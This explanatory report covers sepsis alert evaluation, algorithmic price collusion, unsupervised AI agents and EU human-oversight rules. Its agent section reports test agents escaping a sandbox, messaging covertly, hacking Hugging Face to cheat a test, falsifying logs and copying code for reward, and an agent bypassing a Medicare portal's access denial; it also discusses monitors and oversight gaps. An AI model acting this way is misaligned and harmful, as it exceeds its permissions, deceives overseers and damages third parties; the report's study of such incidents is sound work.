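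Accuracy also matters only if it helps patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, provides the most encouraging evidence on survival. It pooled 18 studies of deaths and found that patients' risk of dying was 19 per cent lower with an alert system than without one, though they were about as likely to need intensive care. If 14 out of 100 patients would otherwise have died, that would mean between two and three fewer deaths. This is an association, and a hospital that installs alerts may improve its training or staffing at the same time. Because the studies covered many different systems, the result supports sepsis alerts in general more than any particular product. The 2026 test of Epic's new version did not measure whether it saves lives.

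### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital may never learn for certain whether a sepsis alert was right. Staff have to wait for test results and signs of organ failure, and billing codes come later still. Even then, whether a patient counts as having had sepsis depends on the definition. Among the same 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health monitoring, and 2,366 under one based on rules for judging hospitals' quality.

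Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis both the model and the staff missed is not counted as a case. The worst failures are therefore the most likely to be missing from the evidence.

A hospital with few sepsis cases also takes longer to detect a decline in its model's performance. Suppose it admits 100 patients a week, seven of whom develop sepsis, and the share of cases the model catches falls from 33 to 20 per cent. The model would then catch one or two a week instead of two or three. The hospital would need roughly three months of cases to distinguish this drop from chance, even if it knew the earlier rate exactly and every record was correct.

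A flood of alerts is obvious within days, and Michigan's nurses could complain about it, but nobody on a ward would have noticed warnings that failed to appear. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore find out that a model gives too many alerts much sooner than it finds out that a model has started missing cases. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, which leaves complaints as the main protection.

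Running a model silently gives cleaner evidence because nobody acts on its scores. Mass General Brigham's silent test found no decline between March and August 2024, but because nobody acted on the scores, it could not detect any drift that alerts might cause. Once the alerts are live, a hospital has to turn them off for some patients to get such clean evidence again. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently in 2026, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for their patients.

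## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Many pricing programs keep learning once they are in use, unlike Epic's sepsis model, which stayed the same after launch while the hospitals around it changed. They learn partly from the prices of competitors, whose own programs may be learning at the same time, so each program adapts to a market that the others keep changing. Through this feedback loop, prices can settle at a high level that no manager or programmer chose.

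Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without an agreement. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, partly because people find it very hard to coordinate without them. If pricing programs can coordinate more easily than people, customers could pay cartel prices even though nobody has formed a cartel.

### Q-learning and a two-seller example

Most simulations of this problem use Q-learning, a method by which a program finds out through trial and error what each action is worth in each situation. The program keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every period:

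Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q_old(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, meaning the prices all sellers charged in the last period, and a is the price the program charges now. Q(s, a) is the estimated value of charging a in state s, counting later profits as well as the immediate one. π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next state, and max Q_old(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any price a′ in that state. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to profit one period later. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the old estimate. The new value is a weighted average of the old value and the sum of the profit just earned and the discounted best future value.

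The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes it picks one at random, since otherwise it might never try the alternatives. The random choices become rarer over time.

Suppose that sellers A and B can each charge a high or a low price, with these profits per period (A's profit comes first).

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 10, 10 | 1, 14 |
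| **A charges low** | 14, 1 | 4, 4 |

In any single period, A earns more with the low price whatever B does. But suppose B's program has learned to charge the low price after any period in which the two prices differed, and the high price otherwise. If A undercuts once, it earns 14, then 4 in the next period, when both prices are low, and then 10 again. With δ = 0.9, the first two periods are worth 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 17.6 to A, which is less than the 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 it would get by keeping its price high. If A undercut at every opportunity, it would alternate between earning 14 and 4, an average of 9 per period.

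A's program can reach this result without any notion of punishment. Against this B, a steady high price is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Suppose A's table wrongly values undercutting at 110, and correctly values the state after an undercut at 4 + 0.9 × 100 = 94. With α = 0.1, one undercut lowers the undercutting entry to 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × (14 + 0.9 × 94) = 108.86. That is still above 100, so the program will undercut again. If the other entries stay the same, this entry drops below 100 after 20 undercuts, and A keeps its price high from then on.

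B's behaviour is fixed in this example. If B's program were also learning, the correct values would shift while both programs were estimating them, and no general theorem guarantees that their estimates would ever settle.

### The simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment on a computer. Two sellers offered slightly different products that cost 1 to make, and customers bought one of them or neither. Each seller's program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.92. It stored only the last period's prices, so its table covered 15 × 15 = 225 states, with one entry for each price in each state, or 3,375 entries in all. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about the market and were not instructed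 to cooperate.

The researchers measured the result by the profit gain, Δ = (π̄ − πN) ÷ (πM − πN), where π̄ is the average profit per seller after learning, πN is the profit under competition and πM is the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If each seller would earn 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, an average profit of 28.5 gives a Δ of 0.85.

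That was also the average in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, and Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings. Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, and it fell below 0.60 when an extra seller entered and left the market at random. When the programs had no memory, or gave little weight to future profit, they priced almost competitively, which is consistent with high prices depending on a threat of later punishment.

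Calvano and colleagues looked for that threat by waiting until the programs had settled and then forcing one of them to undercut the other for a single period. Where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, to around 1.54. The program that had undercut also priced low once it was free to choose again. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. This response, which nobody had programmed, meant that the undercut did not pay in more than 95 per cent of cases. A seller starting from 1.78 typically lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

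### Punishment or poor learning

Customers pay the same high price whether or not a threat sustains it, but the reason the price is high affects how long it is likely to last. If undercutting is unprofitable, a firm with better software still has no reason to try it. If undercutting is profitable but the programs have not learned this, competition could return as soon as one firm buys better software.

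High prices can also arise without collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes recent warnings against conflating the two. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that even simple programs that respond to competitors' prices can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) make the sharpest criticism of the punishment explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same simulated market, and prices rose about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When they forced one program to undercut the other, prices showed the familiar drop and recovery. But when they forced one program to raise its price, which took no customers from its competitor, the competitor still cut its price in 960 of the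 pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same resting point or cycle from every possible starting point. They conclude that the programs are drifting back to where they had settled, whatever disturbed them.

Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation after any disturbance. They also argued that the return was not merely mechanical, because after a small forced undercut both programs cut their prices further, below the forced price. This makes sense in a price war but is odd for a system that is simply returning to a stable state.

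The disagreement over profit is harder to dismiss. In both experiments, undercutting for a single period was rarely profitable. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one program and calculated the best possible series of prices against it, the other seller's profit rose by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that sellers missed out on only 0.2 per cent of profit on average, and that in about half of sessions neither seller could have done better. The training differed in some details, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only five pairs under the original procedure. It is well established that the programs reach high prices in simulation, but there is now serious doubt that the threat of retaliation sustains those prices.

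### Training time and artificial markets

In the original experiment, the programs took around 850,000 periods to learn at typical settings. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, so learning at that rate would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues replied that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs in simulation first. They admitted that such training may not transfer well to a market with different competitors.

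A better algorithm shortens the time needed to reach high prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) uses each experience to update the estimates for nearby prices as well, instead of a single entry in a table. His programs could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at one period an hour. In 36 per cent of simulations, punishment made undercutting unprofitable. However, Frick tested undercuts lasting one period, a test that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider too weak.

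The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. In a real market, a competitor that cuts its price may be undercutting, or its costs may have fallen, and a program that sees only prices cannot easily tell which. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software. It also describes studies in which collusion disappeared when the programs experimented enough, or when researchers moved them out of the market they had trained in. Simulations can therefore show that collusion is possible, but field data are needed to show how often it happens.

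### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Since 2013 stations have had to report every price change to a federal office in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. The same data let a program track every competitor's prices continuously.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study how the software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. They had no list of the stations that had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather (described in a summary with the same title by Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed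 within four weeks, a method that may have misclassified some stations. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, mostly in summer 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

Stations that buy software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, because head office may help to pay for it regardless of local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average.

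That alone would not show weaker competition, since the software might predict demand better. Stations with no competitor nearby help separate the two explanations, because they should also benefit from better prediction but have nobody to coordinate with. Their margins did not rise significantly. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. The study's estimate for markets with two stations rose from 28 per cent in an early draft by Assad to 38 per cent in the draft of January 2021.

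That later draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), put the price increase in two-station markets at 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. It found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then each station had become more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is what one would expect if the programs had gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Assad, Clark and colleagues stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

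The study could not determine whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations had adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The higher margins could therefore have come from separate programs adapting to one another, from a shared supplier's pricing method, or from both.

### Language models as pricing managers

A firm can also have a general-purpose language model set its prices by giving it instructions in ordinary English. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), researchers took an interest in this because Q-learning programs need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, whereas a language model can start work immediately in many different markets. The language model may also have learned about price wars from its training text.

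The newer experiments mostly examine sellers that differ from one another. Calvano and colleagues had suspected that coordination might be easier between programs of the same type, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents. Real firms would have different models, instructions and information. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts four models from four providers in one market and tells each that it manages pricing for a firm with costs of 1.00 per unit. The instructions take the same form for all four, and each model is its provider's cheapest, so differences in pricing should come mainly from the models themselves. If differences between sellers do weaken coordination, customers have reason to worry when every firm in an industry relies on the same model.

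### Sharing data through one supplier

The main legal cases so far concern something simpler than independent learning. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to advise all of them. If that is true, RealPage's program could draw on information that landlords would normally keep from their competitors, whereas a Q-learning program in Calvano's market has access only to its competitors' published prices.

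RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting liability. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, RealPage may not market programs that use competitively sensitive data if the data is less than a year old or relates to active leases, and a court-appointed monitor will supervise the company. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). North Carolina's separate case continued, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in its largest metropolitan areas.

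Renters brought their own case against dozens of landlords. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that their settlements received final approval in October 2026. In *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), a legal expert cautioned that this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The settlements also don't establish how much the software raised rents.

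The Justice Department holds that it needs no evidence of a secret deal or direct contact between landlords. Its proposed settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge would stop even the firm's own software from using one building's non-public data to price another, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. Federal appeals courts are divided. The Third Circuit revived claims against Atlantic City casino hotels that had used a common pricing program, which deepened a disagreement with the Ninth Circuit.

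None of this does much to restrain programs that learn separately. A Q-learning program that reads only public prices would comply with the RealPage settlement, however high it set prices. California has made it unlawful to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, but separate programs can keep prices high without either. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries.

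### Why inspecting one program is not enough

An inspector who read the code of a Q-learning program would find a harmless update rule. The pricing behaviour is in the table of learned values, which makes sense only alongside the other seller's table. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had learned in different sessions, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this with learning switched off, and prices fell from two-thirds of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about an eighth. A program that keeps prices high in its own market could therefore set nearly competitive prices in a laboratory test against an unfamiliar opponent.

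In Germany, a test before launch or a review after six months would probably have found nothing, because margins took about a year to rise. Separating the programs would help only briefly, because Calvano's newly paired programs returned to high profits in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the pricing programs of sellers suspected of colluding and test them in a close simulation of their industry. This could work if the authority obtains every seller's program, including what it has learned. A single firm cannot run such a test because it has no access to its competitors' software and would risk legal trouble by asking for it. But it can compare its margins with those in similar places where competitors still set prices by hand, and start a review if its margins rise without explanation.

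Governments could also restrict when sellers can change prices, since undercutting a competitor is more profitable when the competitor responds more slowly. In March 2026, the German economics ministry proposed a limit on price increases at petrol stations (Siemroth, 2026), but it was reacting to the effect of the Iran war on oil prices. The proposal limited only increases, so a program could still have matched a competitor's price cut immediately.

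### What the manager decided

A manager at a petrol chain who approved pricing software in 2017 decided that a program would set prices, aim for profit and take competitors' prices into account. She probably also decided to leave it alone, since the developers say that a large majority of their customers let the software run without human intervention. She did not decide to match every price cut by the station across the road, or choose the margin her station would earn a year later. She could not have produced that margin alone, because it also depended on what the competing station installed.

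The results gave her little reason to look more closely. At Knight Capital, the firm itself lost money, so its staff knew within minutes that something was wrong. Here the first sign of trouble would have been higher profit, which the software's makers had promised. Drivers paid the higher prices. They could still choose between stations, but this helped them less when neither station would undercut the other for long.

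If the government's account is right, a landlord who signed up with RealPage agreed to hand over confidential data and to take advice on rents that drew on his competitors' data. He could have recognised what he was joining without predicting any rents, so an ethical review before approval could have caught the problem.

The petrol manager is easier to excuse at first, but less so the longer she leaves the program unexamined. If she sees that neither costs nor demand can explain a rise in margins, and changes nothing, she has chosen to keep charging her customers those prices, though in most countries that is still legal.

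## AI agents that work for hours without supervision

Unlike a pricing program, which can only change prices, an AI agent can do many kinds of work because it chooses its own steps. It is a program, usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal and works toward it by searching the web, running commands or editing files. It uses the result of each step to decide on the next. Someone who asks an agent to fix a faulty program does not have to tell it which files to open.

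People usually read a chatbot's answer before they act on it, but an agent may act hundreds of times before anyone checks its work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that one of its models often works on tasks lasting hours or days. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute, and each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of at least one bad action is 2 per cent over 20 minutes and 38 per cent over eight hours, or 480 actions. Whoever started the task approved its goal but not the individual steps, so each long task is a small set-and-forget deployment unless somebody checks on it while it runs.

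### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on 8 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, trying to cheat on the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

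*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or about ten a minute. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day (26 August), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

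Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. A person supervising them could have told them to stop.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

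| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
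| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had knocked out a shared software service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the test and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

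Staff at OpenAI read the warnings, unlike staff at Knight Capital. In June they traced the activity to the right test but let it continue. The attack came two weeks after the June alert, so they had time to intervene.

Unfamiliarity is a better excuse, at least for the first signs. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so an engineer who found a few odd notes in May had no precedent to go by. The excuse is much weaker for 5 July, when staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the shared service. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. Knight had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it corrected one faulty system without asking what else could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

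Even afterwards, investigators found it difficult to establish what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies ways to control them, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that the agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. An organisation that leaves agents unattended and plans to check their logs later cannot assume that the logs are accurate.

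### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier, on 18 June, but OpenAI discovered it later. During a different internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around an access denial and opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

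OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It was reviewing its models' past behaviour because of the Hugging Face attack, and might not have looked otherwise. It took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and did so by e-mailing a public mailbox for reports of security weaknesses. OpenAI explained the month's delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

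The Australian government had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Services Australia took five days to pass OpenAI's message to the government's cyber-security agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that e-mails and texts showed delays in Canberra too.

The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". No one had intervened to limit the impact, which was small because of what the portal contained. If the portal had held patients' records, neither OpenAI nor the government would have known to warn the patients for nearly eight weeks. Services Australia did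 not know about the breach for 84 days, so it could not decide how to respond during that time.

### Pauses and new monitoring

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the hacking test and shut down the research model mainly responsible. On 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work with that family of models, but six days later they found another version still in use. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

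OpenAI's main change to monitoring is to require wider use of its automated chain-of-thought monitors, which read the working notes a model writes as it reasons and flag suspicious ones. OpenAI already had these monitors but had not run them on the tests involved in the attack. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning training and all tool-use evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For its most capable models, the Astra class, it requires them whenever the model uses tools.

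OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible because the agents often wrote frankly in their notes about what they were doing. But the company used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors for its review of past activity, and a known attack is easier to catch than an unfamiliar one.

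OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight lacked a similar disconnection rule. The new rule would have changed the decision of 27 June if OpenAI had rated that alert as severe, because staff had already established that the activity was real.

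At the average rate in July, agents would still exchange about 290 messages and files in the thirty minutes staff took to decide. OpenAI eventually aims to have a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person.

### How much code one person can read

Agents that do exactly what their users want can still produce more work than anyone can check. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, reported porting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language or for another kind of computer without changing what it does.

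That is about 48,700 lines a day. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour spends nine seconds on each line, which is not long for code that has to be correct. At that speed, reading everything once would take 1,339 hours, or 167 eight-hour working days. The engineer would have needed 15 full-time reviewers to finish in the same 11 days. Without help, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute.

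Many programmers would reply that nobody needs to read all the code, because tests can check it. The argument is particularly good for a port, because the old program already gives the right answers. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results thousands of times. A tired reviewer on the 400th line of the hour will miss faults that such a comparison finds at once. Tests can also show where reading is most useful. If they ran 95 per cent of the ported lines, one reviewer could read the remaining lines, about 26,800, in eight or nine days.

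But a test checks only what its author thought to include. OpenAI found an example when it reviewed its models' training. The company had asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward because its submission matched perfectly. Someone could have discovered the copying by reading the record of the agent's work, but not by comparing the results.

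An agent may also write the tests. Carlucci and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an agent adds code to a company's shared codebase, consults that code in its next task, and the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgments. An agent that habitually overlooks some kind of fault will probably write tests that miss it too. Tests written before the port, or by people who did not use the agent, avoid most of this problem.

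New code can also pass its tests without anybody understanding it. The next engineer who has to change it may be baffled by a program that satisfies its users, as Rosenberg's airline analysts were.

In a July 2026 study of AI-assisted programming, He and colleagues examined 802 developers. The developers' output about doubled, while the share of their proposed changes that projects accepted (the merge rate) and the share that projects later undid (the revert rate) stayed flat. The reassuring interpretation is that the developers did about twice as much work of the same quality.

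The same figures could come from lighter review. Suppose a team used to receive 10 changes a week, spent 30 minutes reviewing each and accepted eight. It now receives 20, spends 15 minutes on each and accepts 16. The merge rate is still 80 per cent, but each change gets half the review time. A flat revert rate is better evidence, because bad code tends to cause trouble however carefully it was reviewed. But projects revert only the changes whose faults they notice, and a security weakness can go unnoticed for years. If twice as many changes are merged, a flat revert rate also means twice as many reverts.

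To decide between the two readings, a company could measure the time reviewers spend on each change. It could also have a second person thoroughly examine a random sample of accepted changes to check whether reviewers were missing more faults than before.

### Controllers, control actions and feedback

The Hugging Face attack began in a test and continued because people who had relevant information did not stop it, so better review of each change would not have prevented it. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such failures in advance. It formalizes Leveson's approach, which treats safety as keeping a system within set limits.

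An STPA begins with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analysts then draw a control structure showing every controller (a person, team or program that directs something else), the control actions it can take, and the feedback it receives about what is happening. For each control action, they ask whether a hazard could result if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not, takes it too early or late, or ends it at the wrong moment. Finally, they work out what could lead the controller to make those mistakes.

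Carlucci and colleagues, writing in June 2026, applied this to an AI company whose own engineers use a coding agent. Their model has three controllers: a safety and security team that oversees the engineers and the agent, an engineer who gives the agent tasks, and the agent, which changes the company's code. The engineer and the agent are therefore also controlled. One of the team's control actions is to order an agent to stop. If the order comes after the agent has done the damage, the company has lost control even though the off switch worked. The order may be late because the warning sat in a queue, or because the team recognised the danger but had to wait for approval.

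The company in the model is a generic developer that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, including safety policies and risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their findings therefore do not describe what happens inside any one of these firms. They used two related methods, one to find gaps in published rules and the other to examine how safeguards can weaken through ordinary use even if every part works as designed.

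Monitoring can easily come too late. OpenAI and Anthropic described systems that reviewed an agent's work after it finished a session, and OpenAI reported a review delay of 30 minutes. If an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, a review with that delay would come seven and a half hours after the change. By then an engineer may already have added it to the company's main code.

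Human review is also limited. Anthropic's published figures suggest that its staff read about 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. If the number of agents grows and the number of reviewers does not, each case gets less attention or more cases go unread. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may also lose some independence and check whether the code fits the explanation instead of whether the code is right. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

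The policies behind the safeguards can change gradually. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules as they were while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but the same policies govern the agent, the engineers, the reviewers and the monitors, so all the safeguards can weaken together. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards that each miss one bad change in ten. One bad change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard comes to miss three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get through, even though each still catches seven in ten. Replacing the model with a more capable one can have a similar effect immediately, because staff adjusted the monitors to the old one.

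The public documents also left it unclear who could restrict an agent's use. They named an official who could allow wider internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could narrow that use. They mentioned a power to pause or restrict models, but not who held it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may well have given someone this job without publishing it.

The events at OpenAI fit several of these findings. On-call staff let the test continue in June, the decisive alert came six days after the attack had ended, and the company later said it needed clearer rules on who could stop a run. But the analysis assumed that the agents were being monitored, and OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for the July tests. It had reported that they covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but the tests fell outside that category.

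The analysis has other limits. Its method for studying gradual weakening assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, but some of the agents in July were. Different analysts might draw the control structure differently. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the failure scenarios. They did not rank the scenarios by likelihood or severity, and have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to a simpler control system in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, and say that their work does not yet fully cover systems with several agents.

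Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would give an outside auditor the full data but publish only a summary, because the details could help an attacker. Unlike a published policy, these figures would show whether a safeguard still works.

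### When departures from the rules become normal

Companies may also weaken their safeguards without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. An organisation can drift like this without anyone acting in bad faith. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same drift.

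Barkett and colleagues identify four causes. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to show that a launch is unsafe. People take past success as evidence of safety. Information gets stuck in one part of the organisation. Outside overseers come to depend on the companies they oversee. Barkett and colleagues find the pressure to produce most clearly in the Challenger launch, and the dependence of overseers most clearly in the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to supervise.

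Barkett and colleagues use Three Mile Island, their third case, to show how information fails to get passed on. Perrow blamed the accident on the system, but they point to years of small faults that operators had worked around informally, without reporting or analysing them. They regard the two accounts as compatible, but theirs makes the accident look more preventable, because managers could have investigated the workarounds.

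For AI, Barkett and colleagues' evidence is that companies compete intensely, treat good test results as proof of safety, and largely write and enforce their own safety policies. Several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Barkett and colleagues also cite the Hugging Face attack. It fits well with their account of how information gets stuck, since one team at OpenAI saw the message board in May but the people handling the outage in July did not understand its importance. The attack is weaker evidence of normalisation, because the warnings at OpenAI covered about two months and normalisation usually takes years of small concessions.

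Barkett and colleagues' argument is about what organisations do before a serious accident. OpenAI paused training after one, at what it called significant cost, so its decision does not count against the argument.

Barkett and colleagues' choice of cases is a more serious problem. They chose three organisations that had disasters, much as high-reliability researchers chose ones with good safety records, so they cannot show how often the practices they describe lead to an accident. They acknowledge this, and add that "consistency is not proof". A company that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience, and a resignation is not enough to tell which. They also concede that AI developers employ many people who study these dangers and write about them openly, which was much less true of NASA or Boeing.

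Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from the normalisation of deviance by comparing successive versions of each company's safety policies with the dates of other events. The rules should change when new safety information appears if the company is learning, and loosen when a competitor gets ahead if it is normalising deviance. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be a good subject for this test. After a year of false alarms, staff may want to extend the limit to two hours, and the company could justify that with records showing how long real attacks took to do serious harm. Extending it because a rival had just released a better model would be evidence of normalised deviance.

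## Europe's human oversight rule and the evidence on human reviewers

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for itself and can change it, but the European Union is making human oversight of certain AI systems a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to understand, override and stop systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and border control. Lawmakers assumed that the person overseeing a system would catch its mistakes. For more than forty years, researchers have studied people doing this job, and most of their findings are discouraging.

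### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance, education, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

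- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
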